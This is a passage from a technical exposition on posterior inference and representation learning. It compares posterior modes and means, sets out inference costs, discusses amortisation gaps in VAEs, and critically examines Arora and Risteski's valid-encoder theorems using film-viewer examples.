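At x = 3 the choice between mode and mean hardly matters. At x = 0.8 the mode is zero, even though the posterior puts 70% of its probability on positive values of h. The mean is more accurate there, but it is exactly zero only when x is, so using it loses the sparsity that attracts many people to sparse coding.

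The whole posterior is enough to make the best decision under any loss. If 50% of type-A viewers and 10% of type-B viewers accept an offer, the service should predict that a viewer with record (a, c) accepts with probability 6/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.1, or 44%. If it used only the mode, it would predict 50%. In some models the whole posterior is also short enough to use as the representation. A mixture needs one probability per cluster, and an RBM with binary units needs one per unit. But the posterior over thirty yes-or-no tastes with no special structure would take over a billion numbers. Niculae and colleagues weigh a similar choice for networks with discrete h. Averaging over all values of h tends to require fewer assumptions than committing to one, but it takes more computation.

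A variational autoencoder uses the same encoder for every x, so it doesn't have to solve a new problem each time. The encoder is a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each hidden dimension, and these define a Gaussian q(h|x). People usually take the vector of means as the representation. This vector is the mode of q, and it equals the mode of the true posterior only if the encoder's approximation is good enough.

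Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning*, compared the options on handwritten digits. They trained four autoencoders with 32 hidden dimensions and the same encoder design but different decoders, then trained a small neural network to classify the digits from each kind of representation. The kind of representation made little difference in the autoencoder whose q was narrowest on average, where the mode gave 97.9% accuracy and a single sample 97.3%. In the one with the widest q, a single sample gave 89.3%, averaging the classifier's predictions over 100 samples gave 95.6%, the mode gave 96.8%, and the means and standard deviations together gave 97.1%. Zhang and colleagues used the mode for the rest of their work because it was nearly as accurate as the means and standard deviations together and needs half as many numbers. Handwritten digits are easy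 to classify, so the gaps could be larger on other tasks.

### The cost of inference

Finding the representation takes very little computation for several of these models. A mixture needs one density evaluation per cluster, while probabilistic PCA and the RBM each need one matrix multiplication.

Sparse coding takes more computation, but its objective is convex, so ISTA can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that k steps of ISTA bring the objective to within a constant divided by k of its minimum. Their faster version, FISTA, extrapolates from the last two results before each step, which improves the bound to a constant divided by k². Reducing the guaranteed error a hundredfold takes about 100 times as many steps with ISTA and 10 times as many with FISTA. FISTA may still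 need several dozen steps, and an image-recognition system has to run it on every patch of every image.

This is why people train encoders for sparse coding too. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, considered exact codes too slow to compute for recognising objects, so they trained a fast predictor of the code. It multiplies x by one matrix and passes each entry of the result through a simple curve. Gregor and LeCun objected that such a predictor has no explaining away, so the entries of h for two similar columns both become active. Their own encoder, LISTA, has the form of ISTA with a small, fixed number of steps. They trained its matrices and thresholds to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true mode. A related encoder, which updates one entry of h at a time, matched the accuracy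 of the best conventional method with a tenth of the computation. This is possible because the encoder only has to work on inputs like those in its training data, whereas general solvers, as Moreau and Bruna (2016) note, make no use of the distribution of the inputs.

The posterior mode can be much harder to find in topic models. For α of at least 1, Sontag and Roy show that the objective is concave, so standard methods find the best proportions efficiently. For α below 1, they prove that finding the mode is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no fast solution. (Arora and Risteski cite Sontag and Roy for #P-hardness, a stronger property related to counting solutions, but the theorems establish NP-hardness.) The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every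 element. Each set becomes a topic and each element a word, so the mode uses the fewest topics that can explain every word. The proof requires an extremely small lower limit on the proportions.

The difficulty of the computation also depends on which variables h stands for. If h is the topic behind each word, with the proportions integrated out, finding the mode is NP-hard in general for every α. But it takes polynomial time when the document uses only a few topics, which Sontag and Roy believe is true of many real applications. Sampling from the posterior is not always easier than finding its mode. They show that sampling the proportions takes polynomial time when α is at least 1, although the known bound on the running time has a constant of 10^30. They also show that it is NP-hard when α is extremely small, and they leave the cases in between open.

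Arora, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Provable Algorithms for Inference in Topic Models*, looked for an alternative that needs little computation and has a guarantee on its accuracy. They give each word a fixed score for each topic, average the scores over the document and set small results to zero. They choose the scores so that the average is correct, or nearly so, in expectation, and keep the largest score as small as possible to limit the noise. In the film example, the best scores for type A are 1.2 for film a, −0.8 for b and 1.2 for c. The viewer with four, three and three viewings gets (4.8 − 2.4 + 3.6) / 10 = 0.6, the same as the mode. For two types, their bound on the error of these averages is 0.63 after ten viewings and 0.06 after a thousand, so the agreement in a record this short is partly luck. On synthetic documents, the method took about as long as one iteration of Gibbs sampling,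 a standard method that needs many iterations. It was slightly less accurate than Gibbs sampling, even with a further optimisation step.

Short documents limit every method. With a flat prior, the posterior for the viewer with ten viewings has a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the prior itself. Arora and colleagues prove that identifying which r topics a document contains can require a number of words proportional to r², even with unlimited computation.

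Learning θ doesn't have this difficulty, because it can pool many documents. The frequencies with which pairs of words occur together, averaged over a large collection, can reveal the topics even if each document is short. Learning the topics can therefore be easy while inferring h for a single short document is NP-hard. In a long document, the word frequencies are close to the blended topic distribution, so inferring h is much easier if the topics are known. But learning the topics can still be NP-hard if an adversary chooses them, even when there are only two, according to Arora, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2012) in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*. Efficient learning becomes possible if the topics are separable, meaning that each has an anchor word, one with non-zero probability in that topic only. In the RBM, inferring h takes one matrix multiplication,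 but computing the likelihood, or even its gradient, involves Z, and Arora and Risteski cite a proof that approximating Z to within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

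## When does the posterior mode mislead?

The posterior mode can be a poor summary of the posterior even when finding it takes only one matrix multiplication. Much of the problem arises when h is continuous, because the mode then maximizes probability density rather than probability.

### The mode depends on the scale

Suppose h is the share of a viewer's evenings that go to comedies. The prior is flat, and we have observed one comedy and four other films. The posterior is then a Beta(2, 5) distribution, with density proportional to h(1 − h)⁴. Its mode is h = 0.20.

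Someone else might use the log-odds, u = log[h / (1 − h)], which is a more convenient output for a neural network because it can take any real value. A density measures probability per unit of its scale, so changing from h to u multiplies it by dh/du = h(1 − h). The density over u is proportional to h²(1 − h)⁵, which peaks at h = 2/7, about 0.29. The two analysts agree on the data, the model and the probability of every range of h, but they report different modes.

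The posterior mean also depends on the scale, though less than the mode does. The mean share is 0.286, while the mean log-odds converts back to a share of 0.253. Only the median, 0.264, is the same on both scales.

In topic models, the posterior mode can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the scale used for h. The earlier viewer has ten viewings and a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.5. On the scale of proportions, the posterior density has infinite peaks at h = 0 and h = 1, so the mode is a viewer of one pure type or the other. On the log-odds scale, each exponent α − 1 becomes α, the infinite peaks vanish, and the mode is a fairly even blend with h = 0.58. Held-out likelihood can't show which scale to use, because p(x) is the same on both. A discrete h, such as a viewer's type, avoids the problem because its posterior consists of probabilities rather than densities.

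### Peaks with little probability under them

A very narrow peak can be the highest point of a posterior and hold almost none of its probability. Suppose the posterior of a hidden variable h is 95% a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and 5% a normal centred on 10 with standard deviation 0.01. The density is 0.38 at 0 and 1.99 at 10, so the mode is 10, even though h is near 0 with probability 95%. The expected squared error of guessing 10 is 96, compared with 5.7 for the posterior mean of 0.5. A peak this narrow would be the mode with any weight above about 1%. A search that climbs from 0 would miss the mode and stop at the lower peak, which is a better guess in this case.

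In high dimensions, the mode can mislead even when the posterior has no odd spikes. In a standard Gaussian posterior with 100 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the mode is a sum of 100 terms that each average 1, so samples lie about 10 from the mode, and more than 99% lie between 8 and 12. The density at the mode is e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical sample, but the region near the mode has so little volume that the chance of a sample landing within distance 1 of the mode is below 10⁻⁷⁹.

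Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, examined such high-density points in image models. Given a partly noised image, a diffusion model has a posterior over the clean images it could have come from, with the noisy image as the data and the clean image as the hidden quantity. They derived an equation that follows the posterior's mode, but solving it for real images takes too much computation, so they used a simplified version that is exact only for Gaussian data. On small colour photographs, at every noise level they tried, this version found an image with higher density than all 512 ordinary samples. These images were unnatural. They were blank when the method started from heavy noise and blurry when it started from light noise. From moderate noise they looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none.

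Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, there was a 97% correlation between the model's log-density and how little information an image contained, measured by compressed file size. Six in seven of those images were deliberately blurred, which probably inflates the correlation. The modes here are also whole images rather than short codes, so this is evidence about high-dimensional densities in general and only indirectly about encoders.

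The mode can be a good estimate of h even when it is not a typical sample from the posterior. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the mode is also the mean, and it is about 10 from the true h, whereas a random posterior sample is about 14 away. The mode misleads when a later step relies on typical values. For example, if a label depends on whether h is more than 10 from the origin, about half the samples meet that condition, but the mode is at the origin and always gives the same answer.

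### Ties and lost uncertainty

Types A and B each have posterior probability one half for viewers with the viewings (c, c) and for viewers who watched a and b, so the posterior has two modes and the encoder has to pick one. These two groups make up 21% of the film service's viewers.

Suppose the encoder resolves every tie in favour of A, and the service trains a classifier on the resulting codes to predict who accepts its offer. As before, 50% of type-A viewers and 10% of type-B viewers accept. The classifier predicts 41% for everyone with code A, but the correct figures are 49% for (a, a), 44% for (a, c) and 30% for the ties. If the service writes only to people with at least a 35% chance of accepting, it will wrongly write to all the tied viewers. More labels would not help, since the code, unlike the posterior probability, does not distinguish a tied viewer from a near-certain A.

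### Maximising over θ and h together

So far we have assumed that θ is known. When θ must be learned, one shortcut is to skip the sum over h and find the θ and the values of h, one per data point, that jointly maximise p_θ(x, h). This replaces the posterior in EM with its mode.

On the 1,000 viewers from the EM example, the true θ with each viewer's most probable type has a joint score of −2,345.7 nats. A model that puts everyone in one type scores −2,192.1, and no division of the viewers into two types does better, so joint maximisation discards the types. Each type has prior probability one half, so assigning a viewer to a type lowers the joint score by log 2 nats, while a single type carries no such penalty. The likelihood, which sums over h, ranks the true model higher, at −2,125.3.

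Fixing the split at half and half rules this out but leaves a bias. Suppose we start from the true film probabilities, assign every viewer to the more probable type, and share the ties evenly. All 210 viewers who watched b and c then go to type B, although about 30 of them are really type A, so type A loses their viewings of b. Its re-estimated probabilities are 0.64 for a, 0.06 for b and 0.30 for c, against true values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and further rounds don't change them. More data won't fix this, because the viewer counts already match the true probabilities exactly. EM stays at the true values because it uses fractional counts.

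With continuous h, choosing w to maximise the joint score at the best h may have no solution. Let x = wh + noise, where h is standard normal and the noise has variance σ². For a given w, the joint score at the best h is −x² / [2(w² + σ²)] plus a constant, which increases as w grows. Integrating over h instead adds the term −½ log(w² + σ²), which penalises a large w for spreading probability over values of x that never occur. If the x have mean square 4 and σ² is 1, maximum likelihood gives w² = 3, while the joint score keeps rising as w goes to infinity and h shrinks to zero.

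Sparse coding has to rescale its dictionary columns for the same reason. In the earlier example with x = (2, 0), multiplying the dictionary by ten and dividing the code by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the penalty from 0.75 to 0.075. Limiting each column's length, typically to 1, makes the optimization well posed, but the researcher's constraint then determines the lengths instead of the data.

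Something close to joint maximisation can be useful early in training. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) first trained models without the ELBO term that favours a spread-out q, then gradually added it. These models ended up with more complex posteriors than models trained on the full ELBO from the start.

### How close must q be to the posterior?

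A variational autoencoder adds another source of error because its encoder only approximates the posterior p(h|x) with a distribution q. Suppose the label of x is a function of the true hidden value, y = C(h), and we classify x by drawing h from q and applying C. If KL(q‖p) is at most 2ε², the probability of a wrong answer is at most ε higher than with a draw from the exact posterior.

To prove this, fix x and its label, and let Ω be the set of h for which C gives the wrong answer. Write a for the probability of Ω under p and b for its probability under q. The KL divergence splits into a part that depends only on a and b,

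D = b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log[(1 − b)/(1 − a)],

plus the divergences between q and p inside Ω and outside it, weighted by b and 1 − b. Those are never negative, so KL(q‖p) ≥ D.

It remains to show that D ≥ 2(b − a)². Hold b fixed and consider D − 2(b − a)² as a function of a. It is zero at a = b, and its slope is

(a − b) [1/(a(1 − a)) − 4].

Since a(1 − a) is at most 1/4, the square bracket is never negative. The function therefore falls until a reaches b and then rises, so it is never below zero. Combining the two steps gives 2(b − a)² ≤ KL(q‖p) ≤ 2ε², so b − a is at most ε. The result also holds on average over many data points, with the average KL replacing the KL at one point, because the square root is concave.

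For the bound to guarantee an added error of at most five percentage points (ε = 0.05), the KL divergence must be at most 0.005 nats. For one percentage point, the limit is 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error.

The bound can't be much tighter in general. For the viewings (c, c), let q give type A probability 0.55 instead of 0.50. The KL divergence is 0.00501 nats, and a type B viewer now gets the wrong type 55% of the time, five percentage points more often.

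### Gaps measured in VAEs

Cremer and colleagues measured KL(q‖p) as the difference between the estimated log-likelihood and the ELBO. They also optimised a separate Gaussian q for each image, without the encoder. They could then split the difference into the part due to the Gaussian shape (the approximation gap) and the part due to using one encoder for all images (the amortisation gap). Their figures are in nats per training image.

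| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Colour photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The smallest of these gaps is over 500 times the 0.005-nat limit, and the largest is about 10,000 times the limit. Wider encoders reduced the first two only to 2.56 and 6.74 nats. The gap can also vary widely while the model of the data stays the same. When Cremer and colleagues kept one trained digit decoder and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, the gap was 45 nats.

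An encoder's approximate posterior, q, can be less accurate on held-out data. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, trained a VAE on digits for 1,000 epochs and found that its test ELBO deteriorated. When they froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images, most of the deterioration disappeared. A more flexible q would not have fixed this, because an encoder can overfit whatever form of distribution it outputs.

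Newer experiments still find gaps far above the limit. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) gave a VAE the true decoder for a problem with two hidden dimensions, so that the encoder was the only source of error. An ordinary encoder reached an ELBO of −7.83 nats, and one whose weights a second network adjusted for each input reached −6.36. Both used the same decoder and so had the same log p(x), which means the ordinary encoder's KL divergence was at least 1.47 nats, nearly 300 times the limit. Its means lay on average 1.44 posterior standard deviations from the true mode, against 0.56 for the adjusted encoder. The ordinary encoder had only two hidden units, so these results probably overstate the error of a well-built encoder on such an easy problem.

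In models where each data point has its own independent h, an encoder can in principle remove the amortisation gap, though not the approximation gap. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, prove that for such models some function of x alone gives the best available q for every point. They also show that this fails for hidden Markov models, where each h depends on the one before. If a viewer's mood tonight depends on last night's mood, the posterior for the same film can differ between two evenings, but a function of tonight's film alone gives the same q both times.

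An encoder's errors can also affect the learning of θ. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) studies VAEs for a family of statistical models with hidden variables for each individual. In its convergence guarantee, an amortisation gap that persists through training leaves a residual error on the order of the square root of the gap.

### Why a large gap need not hurt

The bound gives a sufficient condition for a small added error, but the proof does not show that the condition is necessary. VAE representations may therefore still be useful for classification when they don't meet it.

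The film service's posterior mode is a counterexample. Using the mode means using a q that puts all its probability on one type, ĥ, and the KL divergence of that q from the posterior is −log p(ĥ|x). This is 0.03 nats for (a, a), 0.15 for (a, c) and 0.69 for a tie. The average is 0.22, which is 44 times the limit. Yet the mode gives the right type more often than samples from the exact posterior, whose KL divergence is zero.

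Much of a KL divergence can also come from properties of q that no classifier uses. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian in 50 dimensions, and q has the right mean but half the right standard deviation in each dimension. The divergence is 15.9 nats, but people usually take the mean of q as the representation, so they would get exactly the posterior mode.

The bound also assumes a fixed classifier C, whereas in practice people train the classifier on the encoder's output. If q shifts one entry of h by two standard deviations for every x, the KL divergence is 2 nats, but a linear classifier trained on the shifted codes just learns a different offset. This may partly explain why the mode of q worked so well in the digit comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They did not report KL(q‖p), but their encoders seem unlikely to have been hundreds of times more accurate than everyone else's.

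Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) offer a more direct comparison in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*. They trained VAEs on small colour photographs, on randomly altered copies of those photographs, and on new images from a diffusion model. Training on the altered copies or the diffusion images reduced the amortisation gap on test images. They then trained four kinds of classifier on the encoder means of corrupted test photographs. Classification was better on average with the VAEs trained on diffusion images than with the ordinary ones, but worse with those trained on altered copies, despite their smaller gap.

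Some large errors in q matter, and the size of the KL divergence alone doesn't distinguish them from harmless errors in the widths of q. If a posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and q covers only one, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but predictions of a label that depends on the peak can be wrong 50 percentage points more often. Cremer and colleagues found a two-peaked posterior for a digit image in a VAE with two hidden dimensions, and a single Gaussian cannot fit both peaks.

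The bound limits only the error that q adds to the error of exact inference. Samples from the film service's exact posterior give the wrong type for 22.7% of viewers, so a q that meets the 0.005-nat limit could still be wrong for as many as 27.7%. With two viewings per person, no method can be wrong for fewer than 17.5%. With twenty, exact samples would be wrong less than 1% of the time, because the posterior would nearly always concentrate on one type. Arora and Risteski's theorem links this kind of posterior to the existence of a good encoder.

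## What changes if the goal is only a useful encoder?

Arora and Risteski keep the hidden-variable model but change what the algorithm has to deliver. They suppose that each data point arises as

x = g(h, r),

where h is the hidden variable, r is random noise and g is a fixed function. For the film service, h is the viewer's type and r can be one random number between 0 and 1 per viewing. For a type-A viewer, g returns film a if the number is below 0.6, film b if it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and film c otherwise. Any decoder p(x|h) fits this form, so up to this point it is the usual model in different notation.

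Arora and Risteski want the algorithm to learn an encoder that makes data points easier to classify, instead of "focusing on measures of distributional fit such as log probability".

### Valid encoders

An encoder f is (γ, β)-valid if, for a random h and the x that it produces,

‖f(x) − h‖ ≤ (1 − γ)‖h‖ with probability at least β.

The bars stand for any measure of length that suits the problem. γ is the accuracy, so γ = 0.9 allows an error of 10% of the length of h. β is how often the encoder has to be that accurate. Both should be close to 1.

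The labels are C(h), a function of the hidden variable and not of the raw data. C is α-Lipschitz if moving h by some distance changes C(h) by at most α times that distance. It follows at once that, with probability at least β,

|C(f(x)) − C(h)| ≤ (1 − γ) α ‖h‖.

Suppose a viewer is 60% type A and 40% type B, and the encoder returns 55% and 45%. If we measure length by adding up absolute values, h has length 1 and the encoder's error has length 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, the most that γ = 0.9 allows. If the chance of accepting the offer rises evenly from 10% for a pure B to 50% for a pure A, then α is 0.2 and the error in the predicted chance is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The true chance is 34%, and the encoder's output gives 32%.

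The bound applies to labels that vary smoothly with h. If a yes-or-no label flips at 50% type A, an encoder that turns 51% into 49% gets the label wrong, even though its error is tiny. To predict such labels well, most viewers have to be some distance from the boundary.

The record also has to be long enough. When each viewer has a single type, β can't be above 0.825 with two viewings per person, but it can be above 0.99 with twenty.

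The definition depends heavily on what h stands for. In the model where h is a copy of the viewer's record, the encoder that returns x unchanged is (1, 1)-valid but useless. A valid encoder is worth having only if we assume that the labels depend on this particular h in a simple way. Arora and Risteski call their framework a first cut and suggest that data may have several levels of representation with different uses.

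This goal also makes evaluation harder. A researcher can estimate a model's log-likelihood on held-out data, but can't compute an encoder's error on real data, because nobody observes h. Researchers can test an encoder only on labelled tasks and synthetic data.

### A valid encoder implies a concentrated posterior

If a valid encoder exists, the posterior for most data points puts most of its probability near the encoder's output. To prove this, let b(x) be the posterior probability that the encoder fails on x, meaning that h is further than (1 − γ)‖h‖ from f(x). Drawing h from the prior and then x from the decoder gives the same distribution over pairs as drawing x first and then h from the posterior. The average of b(x) over data points is therefore the encoder's overall failure rate, which is at most 1 − β.

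We can write 1 − β as δ². If b(x) were above δ for more than a fraction δ of the data points, its average would be above δ². So for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the data points, the posterior puts probability at least 1 − δ close to f(x). For instance, if an encoder succeeds 99% of the time, then for at least 90% of the data points, the posterior puts at least 90% of its probability close to the encoder's output.

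This is Arora and Risteski's Proposition 2.2. It gives the probability before the accuracy, which is the reverse of the order in the definition. Some of their later results do the same.

The converse also holds if we ignore how much computation the encoder needs. Suppose that for 90% of data points, the posterior has 90% of its probability in a small region. Then an encoder that returns the centre of that region succeeds at least 81% of the time. This is true even if very different values of h could also have produced x, as long as their total posterior probability is small.

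The posterior mode can still lie far from f(x), as in the earlier example with a narrow spike at 10. Topic models with a Dirichlet prior are a more natural example. Suppose α is 0.5 and a viewer who is 60% type A has watched 10,000 films. Nearly all of the posterior probability lies within 0.05 of h = 0.6, so an accurate encoder exists. But the posterior density is infinite at h = 0 and h = 1, so the mode is a pure type.

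This can't happen when h takes only a few well-separated values. If one value has more than half of the posterior probability, it is the mode.

### An encoder for blends of genres

Arora and Risteski give encoders for two families of models. In the first, a viewer is a blend of at most s of k genres, and each genre is a distribution over M films. The blend h lists the k proportions, and the table A has one column of film probabilities per genre. A viewer who watches T films produces a vector of counts x, and x/T equals Ah on average. If a matrix B satisfies BA = I, then Bx/T equals h on average. This is the method of fixed scores from Arora and colleagues, which gave the blend of 0.6 for the viewer with ten viewings.

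The largest score determines how noisy the average can be. Let λ be its smallest possible value, which is 1.2 in the three-film example and is never below 1. With probability at least 1 − 1/k, every entry of Bx/T is within 2λ√(log k / T) of the true proportion.

That is not accurate enough if k is large, because hundreds of small errors add up. The encoder therefore sets every entry below 2λ√(log k / T) to zero. This removes all the genres that the viewer doesn't like, so errors can only come from the s genres that the viewer does like. Each of those is off by at most twice the threshold, which gives a total error of at most

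4sλ√(log k / T).

The number of films each viewer has to watch therefore grows with s² and only logarithmically with the number of genres. It doesn't depend directly on M.

Arora and colleagues computed λ for topic models fitted to real documents and found 1.5 for machine-learning papers, 3.0 for *New York Times* articles and 5.0 for Enron emails. Even with these small values, the guarantee is weak for documents of ordinary length. The *New York Times* model has 400 topics and its articles average 298 words, so the threshold is 0.85, and the encoder would erase any topic that seems to make up less than 85% of an article. Arora and colleagues divided the threshold by 4.5 in their experiments.

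With that change, the encoder's error on synthetic documents was three to five times that of Gibbs sampling. On real documents, where nobody knows the true blend, the two methods agreed on 60% of the three heaviest topics for the machine-learning papers, 34% for the newspaper articles and 26% for the emails.

Arora and Risteski restate this result as their Theorem 4.1, but the restatement has two mistakes. They call the encoder (λ√(s/T), β)-valid, with β close to 1. The quantity λ√(s/T) is an error, since it shrinks as the record gets longer, but the definition requires an accuracy, which is one minus the error. The error is also too small for this encoder, because Arora and colleagues get the √(s/T) rate only by adding a step that maximises the likelihood over the topics that pass the threshold.

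The s² matches the lower limit mentioned earlier for finding exactly which topics a document contains. This limit exists because removing one of s equally weighted genres changes the probability of a typical film by a fraction of about 1/s. Each viewing gives only about 1/s² nats of evidence for distinguishing the blend with that genre from the blend without it, so it takes about s² viewings.

### An encoder for log-linear models

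The other family resembles the models behind word vectors. Each film x has a vector W_x with d entries, and each viewer has a vector h of length 1. The viewer picks T films independently, each with probability proportional to exp(W_x · h), so the viewer is more likely to pick films whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as h. The encoder adds the vectors of the films watched and rescales the sum to length 1.

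This works because the vectors of the chosen films have a positive average along h and averages close to zero in the other directions. Arora and Risteski's proof assumes that h is equally likely to point in any direction and that the film vectors are random draws from a spherical Gaussian with bounded spread c. It also requires d to be at least of order c² log² M, and M to be at least of order d²/c⁴. They state that under these conditions, on the order of log M viewings are enough for an accuracy close to 1.

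That number looks too small, because the proof calculates the average vector of a chosen film but leaves out how much individual films scatter around that average. With 100,000 films, 300 dimensions and c = 1, log M is about 12. Each film adds about 1 unit along h on average, so twelve films add about 12 units along h, but they also add up to a vector of length about 60 in the other 299 directions. The cosine of the angle between the encoder's output and h is then about 0.2, when it should be close to 1. Getting it to 0.9 would take about 1,300 films.

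A better encoder would not solve this. Under this model, one viewing provides at most about half a nat of information about h, so twelve viewings provide at most about 6 nats. Locating a direction in 300 dimensions to within a cosine of 0.9 takes about 250 nats. The encoder is sound, but the number of viewings has to be well above d/c².

Both encoders use the parameters of a probability model, A in one case and the film vectors in the other. These parameters must still be learned from unlabelled data, but maximum likelihood isn't the only way to do it. For blends of genres, the co-occurrence methods described earlier can recover A. For the log-linear model, Arora and Risteski rely on an optimisation that works in practice but had not been proven to converge under their conditions.

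### Genres against neighbours

Arora and Risteski use a simple example to examine whether an encoder is any better than comparing data points directly. Each of k genres has m films. A fraction p of these films belongs to every genre, and the rest are unique to their genre. Each viewer likes one genre and watches T different films chosen from it at random. The task is to predict whether the viewer would like some other film, which depends mostly on the genre.

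Once the genres are known, a single unshared film identifies a viewer's genre. Arora and Risteski's bound is (1/(1 − p)) log m viewings, which is about 18, up to constants, when m = 10,000 and half the films are shared. The chance that all 18 films are shared is below one in 250,000. Even with ten viewings, the chance is below one in a thousand.

A nearest-neighbour method looks for other viewers who have watched the same films and copies their preferences, without learning genres. The table shows how many films two viewers have in common on average.

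| Films watched per viewer | In common, same genre | In common, different genres |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 921 | 85 | 42 |

With 18 films each, two viewers of the same genre are about twice as likely to have a film in common as two viewers of different genres. But if there are 100 genres, other genres have 99 viewers for every one in a viewer's own, so about 98% of the people who share a film with that viewer like a different genre. Requiring more films in common doesn't help much. Each extra film doubles the odds of a shared genre, so a pair needs seven in common before a shared genre is more likely than not, and practically no pair has that many.

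Arora and Risteski prove this in general for T well below √m, which is 100 here. For any fixed number of films, pairs that share at least that many are more likely to have different genres than the same one, by a factor proportional to k. At T = 100, shared films start to be common but are still not a reliable sign of the same genre. For T of order √m log m, or 921 in this example, Arora and Risteski prove that neighbours work if the genres overlap only slightly. The table suggests that they would also work with half the films shared between genres.

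The theorem is about neighbours chosen by counting films in common. In this example, the service could do much better by ignoring very popular films when it looks for neighbours, because the shared films are 100 times as popular as the others. Any remaining film in common would then mean the same genre. With a million viewers, each viewer would have about 160 neighbours, even at 18 films each. Ignoring popular films is a crude form of representation learning, since it uses the unlabelled data to decide which parts of x matter. Still, the gap between 18 and 100 depends on comparing the encoder with a very simple method.

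Arora and Risteski extend the result to manifold learning, which treats the data as lying near a curved, low-dimensional surface. Many such methods build a graph that links each data point to its nearest neighbours, and then use only that graph. In the genre example, viewers of the same genre are slightly more likely to be linked. Arora and Risteski use a known result on finding communities in networks to show that no algorithm, however long it runs, can reliably tell this graph from one that links every pair of viewers with the same probability.

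This result requires each viewer to have only a few neighbours, which limits the number of viewers to around (m/T²)^τ, where τ is the number of films two viewers must share to be neighbours. With 18 films each, the limit is about 31 viewers for τ = 1 and 29,000 for τ = 3, up to constants. Arora and Risteski consider a small number of neighbours realistic. A service with millions of viewers could build a much denser graph, which the theorem doesn't cover.

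### How many labels does an encoder save?

In representation learning, a good encoder is supposed to reduce the need for labels. Arora and Risteski support this with two theorems, one for learning with an encoder and one for learning without one. A viewer now likes s of k genres, and h has a 1 for each genre they like and a 0 for the others. Each genre has a weight. A viewer's score is the total weight of the genres they like minus the total weight of the others, and the label is yes if the score is positive.

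In Theorem 5.4, the learner runs the encoder on t labelled viewers and trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to keep the examples well away from its boundary. If the encoder is nearly perfect, the error rate is at most about

ρ/√t + √(log(1/δ)/t),

up to constants, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. The number ρ is the length of the weight vector needed to give every viewer a score of at least 1 or at most −1. An imperfect encoder adds roughly ρ times its error. (The theorem uses γ for that error, although γ is an accuracy in the definition.) Neither the number of films nor the number of genres appears in the bound. If ρ is a constant, a constant number of labels is enough to beat guessing.

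Theorem 5.5 is about learners that have the t labelled viewers and no unlabelled data. It assumes that the films are divided among the genres at random and that half of all viewers have the label yes. Arora and Risteski prove that no algorithm can then predict a new viewer's label correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + O(stT²/k). This is because a new viewer will usually have watched only films that no labelled viewer watched. The learner has no information about which genres those films belong to, so it can only guess.

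The two theorems' bounds are never informative for the same number of labels, so together they don't show that far fewer labels are needed. Half of the scores must be at least 1 and the other half at most −1, so the variance of the scores is at least 1. A weight vector of length ρ gives a variance of at most 4ρ²s/k. So ρ² is at least k/(4s), and ρ can't be treated as a constant when there are many genres. The first bound then beats guessing only with more than about k/s labels, and the second is informative only with fewer than about k/(2sT²).

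The case s = 1 shows why the encoder can't do better. Knowing that a viewer likes westerns doesn't help if no labelled viewer does, so the learner needs labelled viewers from most of the genres.

A tighter count of the overlaps restores the saving. Each film a new viewer watches is equally likely to be any of the M films, and the labelled viewers have watched at most tT of them. The chance that the new viewer has watched any of those films is therefore at most tT²/M, which is much smaller than stT²/k when each genre has many films.

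In one example, there are 100 separate genres of 10,000 films each, each viewer watches 18 films from a single genre, and 460 viewers are labelled. With an encoder, the labelled viewers cover about 99% of genres, so the learner predicts correctly about 99.5% of the time. Without one, the chance that a new viewer has watched any film the labelled viewers watched is at most 15%, so no algorithm can be right more than about 57.5% of the time. The original bound is uninformative in this case, because stT²/k is about 1,500. The encoder does save labels here, but the learner still needs several labels per genre and enough unlabelled viewers to learn a million films' genres.

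Arora and Risteski's Proposition 5.1 guarantees perfect prediction, given a perfect encoder and about k^s log M labels. The method uses a lookup table with an entry for every possible set of s genres. With k = 100 genres and M = 1 million films, that takes about 1,400 labels if each viewer likes one genre and 14 million if each likes three. Both numbers are far outside the range where Theorem 5.5 limits a learner without an encoder, so the proposition doesn't show that an encoder reduces the number of labels needed either. Theorem 5.4 and Proposition 5.1 both take the encoder as given. Later theorists studied models fitted by maximum likelihood and then given a few labels.

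### Judging a code by reconstruction

Arora and Risteski's guarantees hold if the data really come from the assumed g and the labels really depend on h. Hazan and Ma (2016), in *A Non-generative Framework and Convex Relaxations for Unsupervised Learning*, drop the first of these assumptions. Their learner has to find an encoder f and a matching function d that turns a code back into a data point. The learner's score is the average of

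(error in reconstructing x from its code) + (length of the code),

and lower is better. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its score is within ε of the best score that any pair in some chosen class could achieve, whatever the distribution of the data.

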